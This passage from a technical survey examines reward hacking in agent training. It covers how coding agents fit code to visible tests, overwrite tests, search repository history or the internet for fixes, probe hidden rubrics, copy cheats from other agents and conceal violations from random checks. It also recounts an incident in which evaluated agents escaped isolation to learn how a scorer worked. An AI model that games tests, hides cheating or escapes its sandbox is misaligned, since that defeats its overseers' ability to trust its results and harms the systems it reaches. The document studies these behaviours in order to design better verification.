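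Dropout can't add a missing criterion either. If none of the rubric's criteria penalises padding, no random subset of them will. The stronger judge in this study also used rubrics, so its scores don't show whether readers without a rubric would have preferred the policies trained with dropout.

### What physicians could settle

In all of these studies, another model does the auditing, and the choice of auditor can change the result considerably. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics on tasks that nobody can answer honestly, such as questions the supplied evidence can't resolve. The researchers used three set-ups to check for exploitation of the same 45 rubrics, with the same answers written to exploit them and the same judge's scores, and measured rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%.

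Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts, using different prompts and rubrics, and answers from older models. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These scores support ranking the strong judge above the weak one. But the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the 15–21% of new medical credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

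Physicians could check this by marking a sample of the disputed criteria without knowing which judge had accepted them. They could also compare the original and trained models' answers without a rubric or instructions about length. If they preferred the original, the case that the rubrics were incomplete would be much stronger. If they preferred the trained model, the judges without a rubric had probably penalised length too heavily. With 300 comparisons, a 60% preference would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, enough to detect an effect as large as the panel's.

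The closest human evidence comes from a different task, writing research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on this task, using rubrics that another model extracted from published papers. A frozen copy of the original policy judged the plans. Machine-learning experts then compared plans for 100 research goals and preferred the trained model's in 70% of their judgements. They found its plans sounder, but preferred them for feasibility only 36.4% of the time and for clarity 43.7%.

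The training included two precautions against the problems in the Scale AI study. The researchers penalised plans longer than 750 words. They also used the version from step 100, because a stronger model's scores began to diverge from the training judge's at about step 120. The experts therefore did not assess plans from longer training. A panel of leading models agreed only weakly with the experts on individual plans (kappa 0.30), which is another reason not to substitute a model panel's preference for a physician's.

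## How criteria leak to a policy that did not write them

The policies in the Scale AI study never saw their rubrics, but those trained with the weak judge still learned what it would wrongly accept. Every reward depends on the criteria and so carries some information about them. A policy can also come across the criteria, or answers that satisfy them, while it works. An independent author can't prevent either kind of leakage just by writing good criteria and keeping them private.

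### Seven routes

- *Answers left in the environment.* A coding task often starts from an old copy of a real project, and the copy may still contain the later change that fixed the bug.
- *Answers found elsewhere.* An agent with internet access can look up a published solution. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on hacking exercises, cites an audit in which 16 of 464 successful runs had searched for published solutions or overwritten tests. A model may also remember a solution from its training data, and restricting the environment can't prevent that.
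- *Write access to the tests.* The same paper mentions an agent, built by researchers at UC Berkeley, that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass.
- *Repeated scoring.* Somebody who scores many versions and keeps the best will tend to keep one that happens to suit those particular tests.
- *Reward feedback during training.* The policy drifts towards whatever the criteria accept, including their mistakes, without ever reading them.
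- *Other agents' work.* An agent can copy a trick from a program that another agent wrote.
- *Public descriptions of the scorer.* Papers and documentation explain how common test systems work, so a model can guess how a developer will score its work.

Locking the test file and keeping it on another computer stops the policy from editing the file and removes some of the answers from the policy's environment, but it doesn't prevent the other ways criteria leak.

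### Shortcuts in repository tasks

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team measured several of these routes while training a model to repair existing software projects. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then searched the records of the model's attempts for seven behaviours. The tests passed 59.99% of attempts.

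| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Choosing the final code by guessing how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Changing the test runner or its settings | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
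| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Only the two behaviours that brought in a solution, or information about one, were associated with above-average success. The correlations with passing were weak, at 0.054 for retrieving the solution and −0.113 for the strongest negative correlation. They also don't show cause and effect, since an agent may turn to a shortcut only after honest work has failed, so the low pass rate may partly reflect a hard task.

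The labels are broad too. In one example of "changing tests", the agent had only added a file of its own to the test folder, apparently to reproduce the bug. The frequencies therefore overstate how often the model cheated.

During further training, a monitor checked the full record of each attempt for risky patterns and reduced the reward for shortcut-dependent behaviour. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The averages over three versions of SWE-bench were:

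| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed using a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes (the sum) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Passes without a monitored shortcut rose by 20 points, but the total pass rate fell by almost 8. A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

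The monitor that shaped the policy also counted the shortcuts. If the policy switched to a shortcut that wasn't on the list, the monitor would count its success as clean. People could check for this by reviewing a random sample of the clean passes.

### Searching for answers that aren't there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents look for an answer even when the environment doesn't contain one. Eight models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, worked on 20 problems from three large open-source projects, three times each. They could read the code but not change it, and they had no internet access. Gui had also removed later changes from the projects' histories.

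Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some looked only in the project's history, while others also searched the version-control system's internal storage and then the rest of the machine. One model recalled that the project had since fixed the bug, so it tried to download the fix. When that failed, it worked out a solution from the code.

Only two tasks had no attempts, and both were among the easiest by Gui's measure. Claude Opus 4.8 met the definition of cheating on one task, but its search was probably a legitimate part of repairing a build system.

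Gui chose tasks that were hard enough to provoke this behaviour, and a single search in any of three runs counted. A programmer might also reasonably look for an existing fix unless the client had ruled that out. The results therefore don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work, but they do show that removing the answer doesn't necessarily stop the search.

Gui believes that models acquired the habit of searching for answers from training environments that contained them. This is plausible but untested. One could test it by training copies of the same model in versions of an environment with and without the answers, then comparing how often they search.

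### Current models on CheatBench

Using a published fix is often good programming, but it is cheating in a job interview. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on this distinction. The context of each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work. In most tasks, the agent can come across a clue to an answer, such as the location of a file. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to open the file does.

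The benchmark has ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. One measures sycophancy, or how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's views. In another, the agent draws a picture for a competition, and a settings file reveals where the hidden rubric is.

| Agent | Average over ten categories | Tried to read the hidden rubric | Looked for an existing bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|
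| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 90% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 40% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 100% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 100% | 15% |

An agent's behaviour on one route does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Claude Fable 5.1 usually looked for the rubric but seldom looked for an existing fix, and Muse Spark 1.3 did the opposite. The harness, the software around the model, also matters. Muse Spark's average, excluding sycophancy, rose from 41.6% with its developer's own harness to 96.6% with a general-purpose one.

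Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested didn't cheat less. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step.

The older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones. They found fewer of the clues and acted on fewer of those they found, although the comparison covers only 11 to 20 tasks in each of four categories. Better exploration may therefore increase leakage even if a model's willingness to cheat stays the same.

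Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the opportunities they had planted. The rates also don't show how often real environments contain such opportunities. Agents also cheat without planted clues. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules.

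### Shortcuts that pass between agents

An agent that never finds a weakness in the scorer can still learn about it from another agent. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first created agents that cheat by training four open models on synthetic documents about how test systems work, then using reinforcement learning with a test runner that had known weaknesses. The instructions during reinforcement learning didn't mention cheating, but all four models learned to exploit the runner. Facts about a scorer in a model's training data can therefore be enough for the model to find a weakness.

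The researchers then gave other agents examples of code that two of these models had written for different tasks. They counted a new program as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak runner and failed a stricter one. With ten examples from the first model, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs were cheats, compared with 76.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. With examples from the second model, whose trick looked less like normal code, 18.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs were cheats. The first model's trick resembled ordinary test-support code, so some agents may have copied it without recognising it as cheating.

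Hu and colleagues also passed programs along a chain of agents, each learning from programs by the previous agent that had passed. A simplified calculation shows when cheating spreads. Suppose a small share $x$ of the shared programs are cheats, and each new agent sees $k$ programs. Let $\theta$ be the chance that it copies a trick after seeing one, and $u$ the chance that it otherwise writes an honest program that passes. The share of cheats among the next set of passing programs is then about

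$$\frac{k\theta}{u}\,x.$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, cheating spreads if fewer than half of honest attempts pass and dies out if more than half do. This fits the experiments, in which honest solutions generally diluted the cheats over the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted in several chains on hard tasks. Fewer cheats got through when the agent or a separate verifier reviewed the code, though verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions.

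### How much repeated scoring can leak

Leakage can occur even if no agent looks for an answer. Suppose a developer draws $n$ hidden tests at random from all the inputs that matter and uses them to score $k$ programs, all written before any results come back. Each score differs from the program's true pass rate by chance, and choosing the highest score favours programs that got lucky. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray by chance, the winner's score exceeds its true pass rate on average by at most

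$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 programs and 100 tests, the limit is about 19 points. If all 1,000 were date parsers that handle 60% of dates correctly, the best would typically score about 75%. The limit grows slowly with the number of programs, reaching 26 points for a million. To lower the limit to 5 points for 1,000 programs, the developer would need about 1,400 tests.

The formula no longer applies if somebody uses the scores to design the next program. Small changes that happened to raise the score can then accumulate, and the gain can grow roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is much faster. Reinforcement learning works this way because each update depends on earlier scores. Revealing the result of every test, instead of only the total, makes leakage even faster.

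*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions. The scorer reports a new result only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points and a best score of 60%, a parser that scores 63% gets "60%" back, so its developer can't tell that a small change happened to suit the tests. The paper's guarantee covers submissions based on earlier results but is too loose to be useful with only 100 tests.

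Cynthia Dwork and colleagues suggested another method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The scorer compares a program's visible and held-out scores. If they are close, it returns the visible score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out tests. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Suppose the threshold is about 5 points and a parser passes 82% of the visible tests. If it also passes 80% of the held-out tests, the scorer returns 82%, but if it passes only 60% of them, the scorer returns a figure near 60%. The scorer can return only a fixed number of these noisy held-out scores before the developer needs new tests.

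Both methods work better for choosing between finished versions of a policy than for setting the reward during training, because a policy learns from small differences between its attempts and the methods hide these differences.

### When secrecy gives agents a motive

In OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, agents had to break into programs through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of text as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. Within hours, they had found a way to generate the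 correct strings without doing the tasks, but the benchmark's published paper led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the strings. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check, and concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Telling them how it worked might have removed that motive without making them honest, because an agent that knew there was no check could have submitted the generated string.

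A developer can announce that it runs random checks without revealing which runs it will check. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, conclude that rare checks are enough to deter an agent that understands the rules if three conditions hold: evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out beforehand whether a check is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

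In a simplified version of their condition, an agent gains $g$ from a violation and can spend $\kappa$ on concealment. A check then detects the violation with probability $d$, and the penalty is $S$. To deter the agent, the probability $p$ of a check must satisfy

$$p \ge \frac{g-\kappa}{d\,S}$$

for every method of concealment available. Take $g = 1$ and $S = 100$. If the agent can't hide anything, checking 1% of runs is enough. If it can spend 0.5 to cut the chance of detection to 10%, the developer must check 5%. If it can spend 0.5 to erase the evidence completely, no number of checks and no penalty will deter it.

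An agent that can find out about checks in advance causes a different problem. Suppose breaking the rules unchecked is worth 1 to the agent, and it can give up 0.2 to learn whether a check is coming, then break the rules only if none is. If the developer checks a fraction $p$ of runs, the agent's expected gain is $(1-p) \times 1 - 0.2$, so the developer must check at least 80% of runs to eliminate that gain, however large the penalty. An agent has especially good reason to investigate a scorer that works the same way every time.

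Gans and Holden find that the evidence of the main violation in July survived attempts to alter it. The failures were that the agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task and that OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance. An agent that honestly stops working on an impossible task earns nothing, so it risks nothing by cheating. Giving credit for stopping would change that, though models may respond unevenly, as they did when Zhong and colleagues let them report faulty tasks.

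The theory assumes that a penalty in the reward changes what the agent prefers, but training may not achieve this. Some training methods also divide the rewards in each group by their spread. If one of 16 attempts receives a penalty of 100 and the others score about zero, its rescaled reward is about −3.9. A penalty of 10,000 gives the same result, so a developer using such a method can't make up for rare checks by raising the penalty.

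### Telling less gaming from relocated gaming

A policy that can no longer exploit one route may switch to another. To measure this, a developer could train copies of one model on the same tasks, showing the tests to some copies and hiding them from the others, with every other route equally open to both groups. Suppose hiding the tests cuts the share of attempts that fit the code to them from 30% to 2%, but raises the share that look up published solutions from 5% to 19%. The 14-point rise in lookups would then offset half of the 28-point drop in fitting code to the tests.

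Whoever counts the shortcuts should review a random sample of complete records, not only those a monitor flagged. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says training may inadvertently teach models to hide their cheating. If so, a falling number of alerts could mean less cheating or better concealment. Fresh held-out tests would show whether the work had improved, and a final trial with new kinds of opportunities to cheat would show whether the policy had merely learned which shortcuts were blocked.

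Each existing study covers part of this. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, but they had made the tasks impossible, so there was no published solution to look up. The Qwen team's monitor couldn't count shortcuts it didn't recognise. Gui cites audits in which agents kept trying shortcuts after researchers cut off their internet access. His own agents also kept searching when there was nothing to find, but he didn't train them in the sealed environment. Searches that never succeed earn no reward, so further training there might make them rarer. If they continued at the same rate, sealing the environment would have prevented successful cheating but not reduced the tendency to cheat.

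## What separation costs

Hidden tests can reject correct work because they may require details that the written task leaves out. This failure looks the same as one caused by bad code.

### Correct work that the tests reject

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real bug fixes in open-source Python projects, and agents attempt them without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

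Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, since the audit didn't cover 362 of the tasks. But the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to those, because tests that reject correct work are most likely to be among the tasks that models often fail. Three experts had reviewed every task before release, so careful review doesn't reliably catch these faults.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation after auditing it in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, assigned five to a task in a parallel review, found 249 broken (34.1%).

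The audits describe four kinds of fault:

- *Overly strict tests* require a detail that the task doesn't mention. One task asked pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out behaviour that the tests check. A task for the mathematics library SymPy described one fault in a function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.
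- *Misleading prompts* contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.
- *Low-coverage tests* accept incomplete work, as a date parser's tests would if they contained no leap days.

Low-coverage tests aren't a cost of separation, since a policy that writes its own tests can write weak ones too. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. In about another 25%, the main fault could make the tests reject correct work.

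The best models still passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the 66–73% that the two reviews left unchallenged, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this, and leakage may explain more. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly request, and the model recalled it from a library's release notes. A policy that has already seen the answer has an advantage when the tests require something that can't be guessed from the task.

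Letting the policy see the tests would fix the pylint task, because the policy could read the function's name and use it. It wouldn't fix the task with the two spaces, which the policy could pass only by disobeying the request. Zhong and colleagues counted passing that way as cheating.

### False rejections during training

A person who sees a good fix fail can overrule the test, but nobody checks each case during training. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at the date parser and four are correct. The hidden tests call a function by a name that the task doesn't give, and only one of the correct parsers happens to use it. That attempt earns 1, so the update makes it more likely. The other seven earn 0, which is below the average of 0.125, so the update pushes down the three correct parsers among them as much as the four faulty ones.

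If no attempt uses the right name, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. If one attempt finds the project's own fix and copies it, training reinforces the copying. This last case is probably the most harmful, because looking up the fix works on many tasks. Required names differ between tasks, so guessing them doesn't become a consistent habit.

The usual check on a coding task is that its tests fail on the original code and pass after the project's own fix. This can't show whether the tests wrongly reject other correct solutions, because the project wrote them for that fix. The Qwen team therefore built a judge, described in *The Verification Horizon*, that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. It then decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. One faulty task's entire instruction was "do-while loop", but its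 tests also required an unrelated operator. Another task's tests required a misspelled message.

The team compared the judge with human labels using the F1 score, which combines *precision* (how many of its positive verdicts are right) with *recall* (how many of the true positives it finds). Matching tests to instructions was harder than judging clarity:

| Judge (majority of three votes) | F1 for clear instructions | F1 for matching tests | Precision / recall for matching tests |
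|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 93.8 | 75.0 | 73.5 / 76.6 |
| With examples | 92.3 | 78.7 | 78.7 / 78.7 |
| With examples and the project's fix | 90.8 | 81.2 | 75.9 / 87.2 |

If a positive verdict means the tests match, about 24% of the tasks that the judge with the highest F1 approved still had mismatched tests. The version without the project's fix approved fewer mismatched tasks but rejected more good ones, so a developer with plenty of tasks might prefer it.

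Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than learning on unfiltered ones, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. This supports filtering, although flaws in SWE-bench Pro make it an imperfect measure of the gain. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from more accurate rewards and how much from less wasted effort. Poor tasks were much more common among those the policy never solved, so filtering also freed attempts for tasks the policy could learn from.

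### Expert hours and model calls

For rubrics, the most visible cost is expert time. In the study of medical notes by Shah and colleagues, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics (a table in the paper gives 3,060). That is 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for about $0.02 each, but they didn't have to pass the test that roughly half of the clinicians' rubrics failed.

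At those rates, rubrics for the 12,519 medical prompts in the Scale AI study would cost about $369,000 from clinicians and $250 from o3. The clinicians' rubrics were short, with a median of five criteria. The human-written rubrics for expert science problems in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* average 18.0 criteria, and rubrics of that length would presumably take longer to write. HealthBench needed 262 physicians. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, calls the cost of expert writing prohibitive.

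That judgement seems too strong for evaluation, where a developer can reuse each rubric. Shah and colleagues scored ten notes from each of seven versions of their system on every case, so the clinicians' time cost about 42 cents per note for each rubric. But in the last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, so the clinicians would have to write harder criteria to rank those notes.

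When a model writes the rubrics, applying them can cost far more than writing them. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, model calls for judging cost $0.27 per report. At that price, scoring 16 reports for each of 10,000 prompts would cost about $44,000, compared with $200 for writing the rubrics at o3's rate. Short answers should be much cheaper to judge because they should need far fewer criteria than the reports in one sample, which had about 300 each. Checking the judge also takes expert time. Ten PhD-level annotators labelled that sample. Two of them independently labelled each of 3,695 criteria, and a third settled disagreements.

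Revising rubrics during training requires more model calls. *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to describe images, spent about $111 on writing rubrics for 50,000 images, or $628 including the reference descriptions. It predicts that rewriting the rubrics against the current policy would be far more expensive and would slow every training step. At the same price per rubric, rewriting the full set ten times would cost only about $1,100, so the slower training may matter more than the added expense.

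Agents that inspect software are more expensive than judges that read text. Anthropic's harness, with its planner and evaluator, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The Qwen team ruled out a fully autonomous agent for judging websites partly because of the cost.

### Slower repairs and outdated criteria

An agent that learns only that it failed has to search for the reason. The closest measurement of this effect comes from Zhong and colleagues, who let agents submit up to ten times with feedback on failed tests. Averaged over their models, this raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. In a set of 70 ordinary tasks and 30 with contradictory tests, that would mean about two more ordinary passes and one or two more cheats.

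Those agents could already read the tests, so feedback probably matters more when the tests are hidden. A developer can compromise by having the verifier describe the failed behaviour, such as "rejects some leap days", without giving the date it used. The description still reveals something about the test, but it doesn't give the agent an answer to hard-code.

A separate author also slows updates to the criteria when the user changes their mind. Suppose a company asks for a date parser that reads the day first, then opens an American office and wants the month first. The frozen tests now reject the parser the company wants. An agent that controlled its own tests could update them immediately, but a separate author has to hear about the change, confirm it and issue a new version of the tests.

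Such changes are probably common in everyday work. The coding sessions in *The Verification Horizon* averaged about four user messages each, and the Qwen team notes that satisfied users usually go straight to their next requirement. A contract based only on the opening message would miss those later requests. The team didn't count how often a later message contradicted an earlier one, so the data are better evidence that users add requirements than that they reverse them.

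### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the criteria | When they are fixed | What the policy sees | Main cost | Main remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The developer or the original project | Before the work | The written task | Rejection of correct work | Answers in the environment or in the model's memory |
| Frozen contract | A separate agent or person, or the policy with a reviewer | Before each build | All the criteria | Drafting, and amendments when wishes change | Code that fits only the stated checks |
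| Expert rubric | Specialists | Before training | The prompt | Expert hours | The judge's errors |
| Model-written rubric | Another model | Before training | The prompt | Judge calls and missing requirements | The judge's errors |
| Revised rubric | A model that reads the policy's answers | Never finally | The prompt | Model calls and delay at each revision | The policy's omissions, which shape the next rubric |
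| Self-written tests with a trusted check | The policy | While it works, with the trusted check fixed earlier | Its own tests | Trusted tests or solutions | Mistakes that the trusted check misses |
| Approval of each step, as in *MONA* | The policy, with an overseer scoring its tests | The overseer's standard before training, the tests before the code | Its own tests | Good plans that the overseer can't foresee | Tests that only look good to the overseer |

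A developer can combine methods from different rows of the table. For example, they can use a few hidden tests alongside a frozen contract, or have experts write rubrics for the riskiest prompts and a model write the rest.

### A small code fix

For a small bug, a short frozen contract and a few hidden tests should be enough. Someone other than the agent turns the bug report into a failing test, which the agent can read but not edit. The hidden tests check the same behaviour on other inputs. To avoid the pylint problem, they should call only functions that already exist or that the task names. The agent works on a copy of the project that excludes its later history.

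False rejections do little harm here if a person reviews the failures. Suppose an agent produces 100 fixes, 80 of them correct, and the hidden tests reject 90% of the faulty fixes and 5% of the correct ones. The person reads 22 rejected fixes instead of all 100 and recovers the four correct ones, but two faulty fixes pass the tests. If the developer is training on thousands of such tasks, nobody can read every rejection, so filtering the tasks beforehand becomes more important.

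### A medical answer

For medical advice, the main choice is who writes the rubric. For 10,000 training prompts, clinicians could write rubrics for the 1,000 where a bad answer would be most dangerous, and a model with access to reference answers could write the other 9,000. At the rates in Shah and colleagues' study, this would cost about $29,700, compared with $295,000 if clinicians wrote them all. It makes sense to give clinicians the most dangerous prompts because model-written rubrics did especially badly on safety questions in RubricBench.

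Shah and colleagues also recommend a mixture, with models applying every rubric. They consider it inefficient for clinicians to score answers against a model's rubric, because experts' time is better spent writing rubrics. That is reasonable for routine scoring, but the false credit in the Scale AI study is a reason to have clinicians score a sample too. Clinicians should also compare some answers without a rubric, to catch requirements the rubrics miss.

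### A week-long software build

A build that takes a week needs criteria that can change. For each stage, a separate agent could write a contract based on the user's specification, which the developer would freeze and let the builder read. Final acceptance would then depend on hidden tests that use features in combination. *The Verification Horizon* points out that a full test suite for such a project can easily need hundreds of tests, too many to rely on people to write at scale. The separate agent would probably have to write most of them, with a person reviewing the most important ones.

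A model can handle much of the inspection between stages. When the Qwen team gave evaluators up to four versions of the same project, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the one with the best unit-test score 70.4% of the time, and its choices scored only 5.2 points below the best version on average. Qwen 3.7 Plus was nearly as accurate on average (67.3%), but its accuracy varied by about 10 points between runs. This accuracy may be enough for choosing which version to develop further, but a customer's final acceptance should depend on running the tests.

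If the user asks on the fourth day for time zone support, the author adds a criterion and the next stage starts from the new contract. Finished stages keep their old verdicts, and the final tests cover the new requirement.
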